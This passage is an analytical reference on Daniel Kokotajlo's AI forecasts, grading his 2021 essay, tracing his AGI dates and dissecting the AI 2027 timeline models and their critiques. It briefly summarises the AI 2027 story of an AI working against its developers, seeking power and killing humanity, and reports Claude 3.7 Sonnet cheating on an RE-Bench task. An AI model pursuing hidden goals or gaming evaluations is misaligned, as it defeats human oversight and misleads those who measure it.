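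Collier called the predictions "frighteningly accurate" in her introduction to the Asterisk interview. Neither she nor Roose kept a tally, so both verdicts are impressions, but hers is better informed because she went through the hits and misses with Kokotajlo one by one and pressed him on the misses. Kokotajlo himself said that reality had been closer to the story than he had expected.

Nardo listed five things that Kokotajlo got right and four that he got wrong, and concluded that his technical forecasts had proved accurate while most of his political and cultural ones had not. That division is too neat, because the list of errors omits Kokotajlo's wrong forecasts about chip factories and the use of games to train agents, and one of the five successes, about revenue, concerns business rather than technology. Nardo also relied on Collier's interview and Spicer's scores, so the post adds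 little independent evidence.

Critics have paid the essay less attention. A pseudonymous commenter on a forum of AI sceptics, scruiser, called Spicer's marks very generous and rejected the revenue prediction, one of the predictions that had most impressed Spicer. In scruiser's view, AI companies were still losing money on each customer and had not recouped their training costs.

### How much a score like this can show

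Spicer considered the Brier score unsuitable for such texts. He did not claim that his own method was objective, but he thought subjective marks could still be informative. How informative they are depends on how much an equally honest grader's marks could differ from his.

#### Loose wording

How the revenue prediction scores depends partly on which costs a grader counts. Kokotajlo's sentence mentions only training costs, while scruiser's objection is based on losses on each customer. Even people friendlier to the essay disagreed about which predictions were correct. Spicer ranked the claim that hype would fade in 2024 among the worst predictions, but a reader replied that it had seemed "completely on the money".

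Spicer's scale does not penalise vagueness much, because its middle mark covers both near misses and claims too ambiguous to judge. The share of correct predictions would be 54% if a stricter grader counted the nine claims with that mark as wrong, and 80% if a more lenient one counted them as right.

A grader can at least be open about such choices, as *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* is in grading an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. The grader marks him down for a claim about AI companies keeping their models proprietary, but concedes that it remains true if read as covering only the most advanced models.

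In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could compare many of the later scenario's claims with measured quantities, which left less to argue about. The 2021 essay has few claims of that kind, and Spicer, working quickly, made a mistake when grading the most precise one, a prediction that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10^25 operations. He gave it a high mark and cited a model called V3, which was trained with 3.5×10^24 operations, 14 times too few. A reader pointed him to xAI's Grok-2, at about 3×10^25, which was close enough to make the high mark reasonable, and he corrected his spreadsheet.

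#### Which sentences count as predictions

Spicer also asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to extract predictions from the essay. It found 29, and he considered 23 of them valid. He had missed two of those himself. One was that campaigns to reduce vaccine hesitancy would be an early major use of AI persuasion, and the other was that the chatbot market would grow by more than 30% a year. In his separate trial on an article by Asimov, another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, extracted between 6 and 17 predictions on different runs.

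How a grader divides the essay into predictions can change the average score, even if the grader judges every claim correctly. For example, one sentence covers the size, cost and duration of the biggest training runs of 2023 and their share of Nvidia's chips, and it could count as one prediction or four. Splitting up the successes and grouping the failures together would raise Kokotajlo's score, and doing the reverse would lower it.

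#### Claims that stand or fall together

Two of the three predictions that most impressed Spicer were the pause in model growth in 2024 and the compute figure for that year's largest training run. *What 2026 looks like* presents the second as a consequence of the first, in a bracketed remark that begins with "So". They are largely one insight, which Spicer's method counts twice. The errors also overlap. All four failures on Nardo's list concern propaganda, censorship or persuasion, and follow from the same assumption about how governments and technology companies would use AI.

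Because a few good and bad assumptions decided much of the result, the 35 claims are weaker evidence than they seem. If the claims were independent, a success rate of 54% would have a standard error (a measure of the likely effect of chance) of about 8 percentage points. If they formed seven groups of five, with every claim in a group succeeding or failing together, the standard error would be about 19 points. The true figure is probably in between.

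#### Difficulty in hindsight

A high score for correctness means little if the claims were easy, so the argument depends heavily on the difficulty marks. Spicer was reassured that every claim he marked as wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, which meant Kokotajlo had not failed on anything experts took for granted. But Spicer chose the difficulty marks in 2025, when he already knew what had happened. Hindsight can make failed predictions look more speculative than they did at the time, and successful ones more obvious. The second effect would have lowered the difficulty marks for Kokotajlo's successes, so the overall effect was not necessarily in his favor.

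A claim's difficulty also depends on whose expectations a grader compares it with. Alexander stressed how little AI could do in 2021, when hardly anyone outside research had used a language model and the models struggled to add single-digit numbers. Much of the essay was prescient compared with what the public expected. But Kokotajlo has recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI thought it seemed about right, and many of the same claims would earn a 2 if graded against their expectations. Still, a few acquaintances are not an expert consensus, and a forecaster deserves some credit for recognising which small group to listen to.

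The essay's date is strong evidence against part of this objection. Kokotajlo published it about 16 months before ChatGPT appeared, so hindsight cannot have influenced his predictions, though it can distort how people grade them. The difficulty scale has faults, but it also stops graders from giving a safe guess the same credit as a surprising one.

Spicer also had o3-mini mark the claims. Its correctness marks differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale spanning only two points, and its difficulty marks differed by 0.83. Much of the disagreement probably arose because the model could not search the web and its training data ended in October 2023. A second human grader who marked each claim's difficulty without knowing its outcome would be more useful, but it would be hard to find one who had not heard of ChatGPT.

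#### Forecasts that nobody revisits

People are more likely to grade an essay if they already suspect it was right, and nobody chose Kokotajlo's essay in a way that guards against this. Karnofsky tried to avoid the problem when he commissioned Arb's report. He explained in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he wanted writers who had thought seriously about technologies somewhat like AI and who were clearly not famous just for having been right.

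The bias can also run in the other direction. When Spicer asked for suggestions in *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, one commenter considered naming Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about AI progress, but admitted that the only reason was disagreement with Marcus and an expectation that he would look bad. The commenter also warned against showing policymakers cherry-picked results. A failed essay is much easier to forget when its author is unknown, but failed forecasts by prominent people do get attention. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, for instance, Dan Luu accused Zitron, another sceptic, of picking an unusually low estimate of Facebook's user numbers to argue that the company was in decline.

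One remedy is to collect predictions from many people before checking any of them, roughly as *2025 in AI predictions* does. For 2021, a natural starting point would be AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), which aimed to write and collect plausible future histories of AI. Not all of its stories would be fair comparisons with Kokotajlo's, because the project also aimed to illustrate hypothetical extinction scenarios and proposed safe ones, whether or not the writer thought them the most likely outcome.

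The more people who attempted forecasts like Kokotajlo's, the more selection could have inflated his reputation. If thousands of people had published detailed forecasts of the next five years of AI in 2021, one of them could easily have matched events this well by luck. Very few did, so such luck can explain only a modest part of his success. Selection distorts the praise more than the score, because Spicer marked the misses as well as the hits, while most people who quoted the result remembered the hits.

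## His stated dates for AGI from 2018 to January 2026

The January 2026 headlines were about Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, a forecast that nobody can score yet. He has stated this date often enough that we can trace how it changed. Lifland collected the statements, mostly from old posts, comments and tweets, for the AI Futures Project's January 2026 correction. Kokotajlo began thinking about AGI around 2013 and considered it plausible within his lifetime, but Lifland found no figures from before 2018.

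| Date | Median | Event | Basis for the figure | Reason for the move, if known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Human-machine intelligence parity | Reconstructed from a 30% chance by 2040 | First figure |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Human-level machine intelligence | Reconstructed from a 40% chance by 2040 | None given |
| November 2020 | 2030 | "Point of no return" | Stated at the time | Views formed over about six months |
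| August 2021 | 2029 | "AI timelines" | Recalled in December 2022 | None given |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | "Timelines" | Recalled later | No move |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI | "Shortened somewhat" stated at the time; the year recalled in 2025 | None given |
| November 2023 | 2027 | 99% of fully remote jobs automatable | Stated at the time | No move |
| January 2024 | 2027 | AGI | Lifland's entry, without a quotation | No move |
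| February 2024 | 2027 | AGI | Stated at the time | No move |
| January 2025 | 2027 | AGI | Stated at the time | No move |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI | Stated at the time | Benchmarks-and-gaps argument; pretraining slowdown |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Intelligence explosion | Alexander's statement at the time | No move |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI | Stated at the time | Agreement with Ryan Greenblatt's reasoning |
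| November 2025 | About 2030 | AGI | Stated at the time | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI | Stated at the time | New forecasting model |

### How solid the early figures are

Of the medians in the table from before November 2023, Kokotajlo stated only the November 2020 one at the time. The 2070 figure has the weakest support. He had given a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040 on the forecasting site Metaculus, and Lifland wrote that this "maybe means something like 2070 median?"

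Calculating a median from a 30% chance by one date requires a further assumption. If we assume that AGI had the same chance of arriving in each year, given that it hadn't arrived already, 30% by 2040 implies a median around 2060, and the 40% from early 2020 implies a median in the late 2040s. Lifland's guesses are later, which is reasonable for a forecaster who thinks AGI might prove very hard.

Kokotajlo's own memory points to earlier dates. On 30 November 2020, in the comments under *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020), which he posted under the username kokotajlod, he wrote that "a year or two ago" he would probably have put his median 20 to 25 years away, or around 2040 to 2045. This fits the 40% figure from early 2020 fairly well, but it is hard to reconcile with the 30% figure from 2018, because he would have had to add another 20 percentage points in the five years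 after 2040. His memory was fresher than Lifland's reconstruction, but only the Metaculus percentages were recorded at the time. It is therefore uncertain whether he brought his AGI date forward by 40 years in under three years, since the true change may have been half that.

In early November 2020, Kokotajlo opened *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (2020) by saying that his timelines had been shortening and that he and many of his colleagues were rethinking their priorities. Later that month he said he had formed his views mostly in the previous six months. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 near the start of that period, but he did not give it as the reason. He described his method as similar to Cotra's. He started with a range of guesses about how much computing power AGI would need, ruled out the amounts that developers had already tried,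 and projected how quickly falling prices would make the rest affordable.

### Different events in one series

The November 2020 figure is for a milestone of Kokotajlo's own, the "point of no return", when it becomes too late to reduce the danger from AI. A month earlier, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), he had argued that people planning for AI risk should care most about this point, which could come well before an AI takes control. One of his examples would not require AGI. In it, AI persuasion tools divide society so badly that it can no longer take the problem seriously.

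He could therefore give a 50% chance of passing that point by 2030 and still have a later median for AGI. Some of the apparent drop from 2050 to 2030 may come from the change in the event being forecast. When his date moved from 2030 to 2029 the following year, his median for AGI may have fallen by more than one year.

The later changes in the event he was forecasting probably matter less. The 2023 figure comes from *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023), a written dialogue in which he gave a median of four years for AI that could do 99% of the jobs people then did entirely remotely. He was forecasting when AI would be able to do those jobs, not when employers would replace workers with it. When a reader asked how that milestone related to others, Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI would first be able to do the remote work, then to overpower humanity, then to do 99% of all tasks,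 including physical ones. He expected all three in the same year and possibly the same month.

Someone who expects AI to advance that abruptly can switch between definitions of AGI without moving the date much. If a forecaster instead expected years to pass between automating remote work and automating everything else, dates given under different definitions could not be compared as one series. Lifland uses TED-AI as the common definition throughout, and says Kokotajlo understood even the 2018 Metaculus question in roughly that sense.

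### Joining and leaving OpenAI

Kokotajlo's median fell to 2027 in 2022, the year he joined OpenAI. It is unclear whether he lowered it because of something he learned there, partly because the AI Futures Project's list gives two dates for his arrival. It quotes Kokotajlo as saying he joined in early 2022 with a median of 2029, but the next entry has him joining in late 2022. TIME gives only the year. If he joined early in the year, his median stayed at 2029 for some months before it fell, but if he joined late, it fell around the time of both his arrival and the release of ChatGPT.

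Kokotajlo's median did not visibly change at first after he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. Nine months later, he wrote in a comment under *AI Timelines*, "I still have 2027 as my median year for AGI." So his early date did not depend on being surrounded by OpenAI staff, though he may still have been relying on what he had learned there. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, which also supports a median of about 2027 for early 2024.

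In the January 2025 comment, Kokotajlo said AI had improved faster than he expected on tests of long, independent work, such as RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluator METR. But new large models were arriving more slowly than he expected. GPT-5 had not appeared, and pretraining seemed to be running short of data, which he had not expected until about GPT-6. On balance, he did not change his median.

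In February he moved it to 2028. He wrote that the main reason among many was the "benchmarks and gaps" argument, which Lifland and the researcher Nikola Jurkovic were developing. The argument starts with an estimate of when AI will master a benchmark such as RE-Bench, then adds time for the abilities that real work requires but the benchmark does not test. Kokotajlo added that the argument probably convinced him because events like the pretraining slowdown had already shaped his intuitions.

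That is unusually candid, but it makes his stated reason harder to assess. He already knew about the slowdown in January, and it did not change his answer then. The new argument may have made him take it more seriously, or he may have been slow to accept evidence against his forecast. The change may also have been very small. If his median moved from December 2027 to January 2028, the year he gave would change from 2027 to 2028, and Lifland's chart, which plots a year given without a month at its midpoint, would show a 12-month delay.

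In August, Kokotajlo made a larger move, to a median of about the end of 2029. He said that he agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's reasoning, though not with his exact numbers. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt explained that he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible and had not seen it. He now thought that most ways of fully automating AI research before 2028 would need a fairly large breakthrough, not just steady improvement of known methods. The lack of unusually fast progress was a good reason to move a date, because Greenblatt had considered in advance what such progress would look like.

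### Whether AGI is always a few years away

Sceptics often complain that people who predict AGI always put it a few years away. We can test this on Kokotajlo by subtracting the date of each statement from the median he gave, using Lifland's midpoints. In December 2022, for instance, his median was mid-2027, which was 4.6 years away (2027.5 minus 2022.9).

| Date of statement | Median, as plotted | Years remaining |
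|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Mid-2030 | 9.6 |
| August 2021 | Mid-2029 | 7.9 |
| December 2022 | Mid-2027 | 4.6 |
| January 2025 | Mid-2027 | 2.5 |
| April 2025 | Mid-2028 | 3.2 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 |

The complaint is accurate if we start in December 2022, since three years later he forecast that AGI was slightly further away. His record during 2025 was worse than the complaint suggests, because his median date slipped by about three and a half years in 12 months.

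But from November 2020 to January 2025 the wait shrank by about seven years while only four passed, because he was also bringing the date forward. If we compare only the first and last rows, his forecast looks very steady. His median was about 2030 in November 2020 and December 2030 more than five years later, by which time the wait had halved. The first median was for the point of no return, so the match is partly luck. Still, whether the complaint seems fair depends largely on which statement a critic starts from.

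None of Kokotajlo's medians has passed yet, so he has not been replacing expired deadlines, as the complaint usually suggests. The earliest was 2027. If that year ends without AGI, his median will have been too early, but he considered that as likely as its being too late.

A forecast date that keeps moving later isn't always a mistake. Suppose AGI depends on a discovery that has about a 13% chance of happening each year. The median wait is then about five years, and it is still five years after each year without the discovery. A forecaster who knew the exact odds would say "about five years" every January until AGI arrived. Kokotajlo, however, expects computing power and AI's own abilities to keep building towards AGI. His median date should therefore move back more slowly than in this example, and the expected wait should shrink when progress matches his expectations.

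### Whether his revisions were predictable

A sharper test is the direction of his revisions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) says, "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update." A Bayesian is someone who uses the rules of probability theory to adjust probabilities to new evidence. If you are sure that next year you will think AGI by 2030 is less likely than you do now, you already have reason to lower your estimate today.

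Strictly, the rule is that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is. Imagine a forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030. She sees a 30% chance of a breakthrough in the coming year, which would raise her estimate to 80%. Without a breakthrough, her estimate has to fall to about 37%, because 0.3 × 80% plus 0.7 × 37% is about 50%. She can therefore predict that her estimate will probably fall, but not that it will be lower on average, because the less likely rise would be larger than the fall.

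A forecaster who expects progress to come in rare jumps should usually move their forecast slightly later, which weakens the case against Kokotajlo's run of later dates in 2025.

The rule also applies only to probabilities, not to medians, which can shift just because time passes. In the invented forecast near the beginning of this reference, the milestone had a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a median arrival date in late 2029. If 2026 and 2027 pass without it, the forecaster has to scale the remaining 75% up to 100%, which moves the median to the first half of 2031 even though nothing else about the forecast has changed.

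In a discussion soon after the 2021 essay, Kokotajlo gave a 20% chance of passing the point of no return within five years. He said that getting through those years without passing it would count against his short timelines to that extent. But it would not necessarily lengthen his timelines overall, because progress in those years might count even more heavily against the view that AGI was 20 or more years away.

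The fact that AGI didn't arrive in 2025 explains little of the change in his forecast that year. If he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2025 and about 20% in each of the years around his median (his actual figures may differ), ruling out 2025 would have delayed the median by only about three months. He changed his mind about the pace of progress, and the question is whether he could have anticipated that change.

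His median changed eight times in the series, moving earlier the first four times and later the last four. If each move's direction had been random, the chance of so few reversals would have been 1 in 16. He seems to take in news too slowly, adjusting part of the way and then having to adjust again. His response to the pretraining slowdown is consistent with this, since he noted it in January 2025 but did not act on it until February.

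The evidence is much weaker than those odds suggest. The last two moves may not have been real changes, since "end of 2029", "around 2030" and "December 2030" could be one slightly vague opinion stated three ways. Without those two moves, if the direction of each move were random, there would be this few reversals nearly one time in five. The midpoint convention could also have created a reversal. The summary of Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, recorded on 9 September 2025, gives his median as 2029. Lifland did not include that figure, but his convention would have placed it at mid-2029, half a year earlier than the August figure and a full year earlier than the November one.

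The comparison with random directions also wrongly treats the moves as independent. Each one started from the previous median and responded to much of the same news, which Kokotajlo heard partly from people who were revising their own forecasts, including Lifland, Jurkovic and Greenblatt. FutureSearch plotted the medians of a group of forecasters and found that only one moved to an earlier date during 2025. That makes a purely personal bias less likely, but it does not show that the moves were unpredictable, because forecasters who persuade one another can all be slow to update.

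The delays ended in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", moved the group's AGI medians about a year and a half earlier. Neither the four delays nor this one reversal is enough to judge his forecasting.

A proper test would track the probability he gave to one event happening by a fixed date, ideally for many events and many forecasters. The spread of his forecast matters as well as its middle. The AI Futures Project told a reader that a year of new evidence should on average make the team more certain, but moving to later dates could make it less certain by spreading the probability over more years.

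Kokotajlo published full probability distributions in November 2023, February 2024 and January 2026, but three are too few to follow his views since 2018, and the first is about remote jobs rather than AGI. The longest comparison the record allows is for human-level AI by 2040, to which he gave a 30% chance in 2018 and 40% in early 2020. In September 2025, after most of that year's delay to his forecast dates, he gave an 80 to 90% chance of AGI within a decade, or by about 2035, according to the summary of the Rodriguez interview.

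## The April 2025 forecasts behind AI 2027

The newspapers that reported a delay in January 2026 measured it from the scenario *AI 2027*. One of the scenario's supplements described two computer models for forecasting when AI would automate coding. The scenario, the models and the authors' own beliefs all gave somewhat different dates.

### The story and its two endings

The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are a few months behind it. As Lifland summarised it for AXRP, AI makes progress in AI software 50% faster in early 2026 and takes over nearly all of the company's coding in early 2027, when China steals its best model. During 2027, AI automates the rest of the research, each generation helps to build a better one, and the company has superintelligence by the end of the year. Staff see signs that the AI is working against them, someone leaks a memo to the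 New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company continues at full speed, the AI builds successors that share its own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, which works.

The authors wrote the race ending first and thought it was more likely than the other ending. Lifland said they had tried to write a happy ending that did not depend on making AI safe within two or three months, but could not find a realistic way for governments to allow more time. They also worried that readers would think they were overconfident if they published only one ending.

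The authors knew that many of the details were unlikely. In the story, the AI comes to value things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources and influence, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%. He also thought the story might contain too few surprises. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once in two years, but an author who always chooses the more likely option for each month will never include it.

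### What the authors believed about the dates

In the AI 2027 scenario, the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives Kokotajlo's median for the SC when AI 2027 was published as 2028 and Lifland's as 2030. Lifland's median for AGI was about 2031, down from the mid-2030s a year earlier. The whole team saw 2027 as the most likely single year or close to it.

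Lifland's two medians are only about a year apart because he thought AI research could speed up sharply once AI did the coding. He also expected the next stage to be shorter if the superhuman coder (SC) arrived early. If developers automate coding soon, they will have needed relatively little extra computing power and research, which suggests they won't need much more to reach superintelligence.

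The story's dates did not come from the models. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote the timelines supplement late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The supplement mostly explained views the team already held. Kokotajlo's original case for 2027 was simpler. In early 2024 he thought AI was already very good at most things except "long-horizon agency", the ability to keep making progress on a task with many steps, notice mistakes and change course. Developers had done little training aimed at that skill, and he thought that increasing this training by a few factors of ten might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark that AI would fail to master by the end of 2027 if current trends continued.

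Mistakes in the models therefore do not refute his date, but they do weaken the published case for it.

### Time horizons and effective compute

Both models depend on the time horizon, a measure that METR introduced shortly before *AI 2027* came out. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and give the same tasks to AI systems. The systems nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person less than a minute and fail more often as the tasks get longer. The researchers fit a curve to the success rate, and the time horizon is the task length at which that curve falls to 50% or 80%. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds four times out of five at tasks that take a person 15 minutes, however long the AI takes.

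METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since the start of 2024, though only a few models support the faster rate. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* responded to the criticism that its forecasts relied too heavily on extending straight lines by calling such a line a great place for a forecast to start.

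Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, noted that the measure averages only the times of people who finish a task. If one person in 10,000 can do something in an hour and everyone else fails, it counts as a one-hour task. The people METR timed were also often new to the code they were working on. On problems from METR's own software, such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. Timing newcomers therefore makes AI look better than it would beside an AI company's staff.

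Lifland relates the time horizon to effective compute rather than calendar time because the pace of progress could change. It could slow, since AI companies cannot keep adding computing power and researchers at their recent rate for many years, or accelerate as AI does more of the research. Effective compute is the amount of computing power it would take to train an equally capable AI using the methods of a fixed reference year. If a company doubles the computing power it uses for training while better methods halve the amount needed for any given result, its effective compute rises fourfold. The April 2025 models used the same idea with a unit called the "2024-month", the progress that AI made in an average month of 2024.

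### Extending METR's trend

In the simpler model, called time horizon extension, the forecaster chooses the time horizon an SC would need and works out how long METR's trend would take to reach it. The forecaster then adds time for making the AI fast and cheap enough, shortens the total to allow for AI's help with research, and subtracts the lead that companies' internal models have over their public ones. The AI 2027 timelines supplement gives separate inputs for Lifland and Jurkovic. The brackets show the range that each considered 80% likely to contain the true value. Horizons are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

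| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic, where different |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | |
| Time horizon needed for an SC | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Time per doubling at the start | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | |
| Chance that doublings speed up, stay constant or slow down | 45%, 45%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | |
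| Speed of algorithmic progress with an SC, against none | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | |

Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company could probably automate large coding jobs. He raised his threshold to ten years, longer than most software projects last, because METR's tasks have clearer goals and quicker feedback than real work, so an AI's score on them overstates what it could do on the job. Jurkovic, who worked on the same document and studied the same data, thought a much smaller allowance was enough and chose a threshold about one-eightieth as long.

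#### Why the shape of the curve matters

The time horizon grows exponentially if every doubling takes the same time, and superexponentially if each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the model's superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

The table below starts from 15 minutes and uses 4.74 months for the first doubling, the midpoint of Lifland's range on a logarithmic scale. It leaves out AI's help with research, so the months are 2024-months.

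| Doublings | Time horizon reached | Months, constant doublings | Months, each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 24 | 19 |
| 10 | 1.6 months | 47 | 31 |
| 16.3 | 10 years | 77 | 39 |
| 20 | 131 years | 95 | 42 |
| 30 | 134,000 years | 142 | 45 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 47 |

The last row follows from the formula for a geometric series. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, n doublings take T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10 × T, or 47 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into just under four years.

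The choice of threshold matters much less if each doubling takes less time than the last. Getting from Jurkovic's threshold to Lifland's then takes eight months, compared with 30 if the doubling time is constant.

Making the AI fast and cheap adds 3.9 months, which brings the time until an SC to 81 months with constant doublings and 43 with shrinking ones. AI's help with research then shortens both. Under Lifland's inputs, that help makes algorithmic progress about 10% faster at the start and 8.5 times as fast by the time an SC exists. Half of overall progress in the model comes from better algorithms and half from extra computing power, and AI speeds up only the first half. Overall progress is therefore 4.75 times as fast by then as it was in 2024.

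The formula in the original code shortens the 81 months to about 42 and the 43 months to about 22. Subtracting the 1.2-month internal lead and counting from April 2025 gives an SC in September 2028 if each doubling takes the same time, and in January 2027 if each takes less time than the last. Changing that one assumption moves the date by 20 months. Lifland's median from the full simulation, which drew every input at random, was August 2027.

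### Starting from a research benchmark

Lifland gave significantly more weight to the other model, which quantifies the benchmarks-and-gaps argument. The benchmark is METR's RE-Bench, and the gaps are the abilities an SC needs that RE-Bench does not test.

The forecasters used five of RE-Bench's seven tasks. They dropped one because an AI could do well on it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best-scoring model, reliably cheated on it. They estimated that the best human would score about 1.5 in eight hours. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores suggested that AI would reach 1.5 during 2026. The forecasters then replaced that result with their own wider ranges. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

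They estimated how long each remaining gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. These are Lifland's medians.

| What the AI still has to learn | Months |
|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 |
| Codebases of up to 500,000 lines or more | 3 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 |
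| The specific work of an AI company | 1.7 |
| Working 30 times faster, in 30 times as many copies as there are human engineers | 6.9 |
| Anything the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 |

The months add up to about three and a half years. As in the simpler model, AI's help with research then shortened the total. The random draws were correlated, so if one gap was hard to close in a simulated future, others usually were too. In the model, computing power and the number of human researchers also grew more slowly from about 2028 or 2029.

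Most of these estimates had little data behind them. To estimate the gap for vague instructions, Lifland started with how much worse AI does on RE-Bench when it cannot keep the best-scoring of many attempts, which he guessed was worth 1 to 18 months of progress. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is much harder to check than RE-Bench tasks, then took 10 to 50% of the result because AI would have learned some of the skill by then. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, and it gave 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him. This is a reasonable way to make a guess explicit, but the answer can be wrong by a factor of seven in either direction and still fall inside his range, and a reader who saw only the finished chart would not know that.

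| Forecast for the SC, April 2025 | Lifland's median (80% range) | Jurkovic's median (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |

Both men's final forecasts were later than the results of either of their models, because they expected wars, economic trouble and other factors missing from the models to slow progress more than speed it up. FutureSearch supplied a third forecast, 2033, which was later still. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains that this was partly because governments might intervene.

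### The critique by titotal and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the two models after working through their code and the written explanation. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time and in detail that December. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each under a scheme that rewarded people for finding errors.

#### Whether the trend should bend upwards

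The most important disagreement was over the superexponential curve. In titotal's view, the authors had given 40 to 45% of their probability to an unusual curve without good evidence for it, since the recent speed-up in METR's data could be temporary or a move to a faster but steady rate. To show how weakly the data constrained the choice of curve, titotal fitted two curves that matched it about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

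Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that many lines fit the data and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence. They conceded that their April reasoning was underdeveloped, and they withdrew one argument, about the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it. But they now thought 45% had been too low a probability for superexponential growth, and by 2026 Lifland put it at about 90%.

Their main argument is that an AI much better than people at every coding task would have an infinite time horizon, because no task that people can finish would be too long for it. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential. The AI Futures Project illustrated this with human programmers running at 100 times normal speed. A programmer with a 2% chance of finishing a very long task on any one attempt would have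 time for 100 independent attempts. If the programmer could recognise success, the chance of finishing would be 87%, above the 80% that the measure requires.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish the time horizon at which the curve begins to bend. The forecast depends on the bend beginning somewhere between 15 minutes and a few years. The supplement acknowledged in April that even if infinite time horizons were possible, it was unclear how much this revealed about growth over the relevant range.

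For that range, Lifland relied on a more intuitive argument. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks means learning many separate pieces of knowledge, whereas going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly means getting better at planning and correcting mistakes. Those skills help with every long task, so he expects the later doublings to be easier. To test the 10% figure, he estimated how hard various jumps would be, then calculated how much easier each doubling would get. His estimates implied about 7% between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. By his own account, the curve therefore rises too steeply at first and not steeply enough later. He kept it because he had not found a better one that was equally simple, and he did not consider his estimates strong evidence.

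#### Weak sensitivity to the starting point

The formula for the time until the horizon becomes infinite, 10 × T, includes the time per doubling (T) but not the current time horizon. Changing the current horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds therefore doesn't change the date on which it becomes infinite. The critic titotal took this as a sign that something was badly wrong with the model.

Lifland replied that nobody should change the starting point alone. If doublings get easier as AI improves, an AI with a much shorter time horizon would also be doubling it more slowly, so T should be larger and the whole curve should move later. That answers the nanosecond example, but it also confirms that the superexponential date depends almost entirely on the current time per doubling and how much shorter each doubling is than the last. The April model fixed that reduction at 10%, which puts the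 infinite horizon 47 months away. At 5% it would be 95 months away, and at 15% it would be 32. Lifland let the rate vary from May onward, which moved the median by only about a month, so the choice of rate mattered more to any single projected curve than to the overall forecast.

#### The graph that did not come from the model

The *AI 2027* website showed a curve of rising time horizons next to the results of past AI models. Alexander and Kokotajlo later posted versions with new results, which they said were consistent with their prediction, though Kokotajlo warned that it was "way too early to call". The curve was not an output of either forecasting model, as titotal discovered. Each doubling was meant to be 15% easier than the last, not 10%, and one recent AI model appeared at 30 minutes when its measured time horizon was 15.

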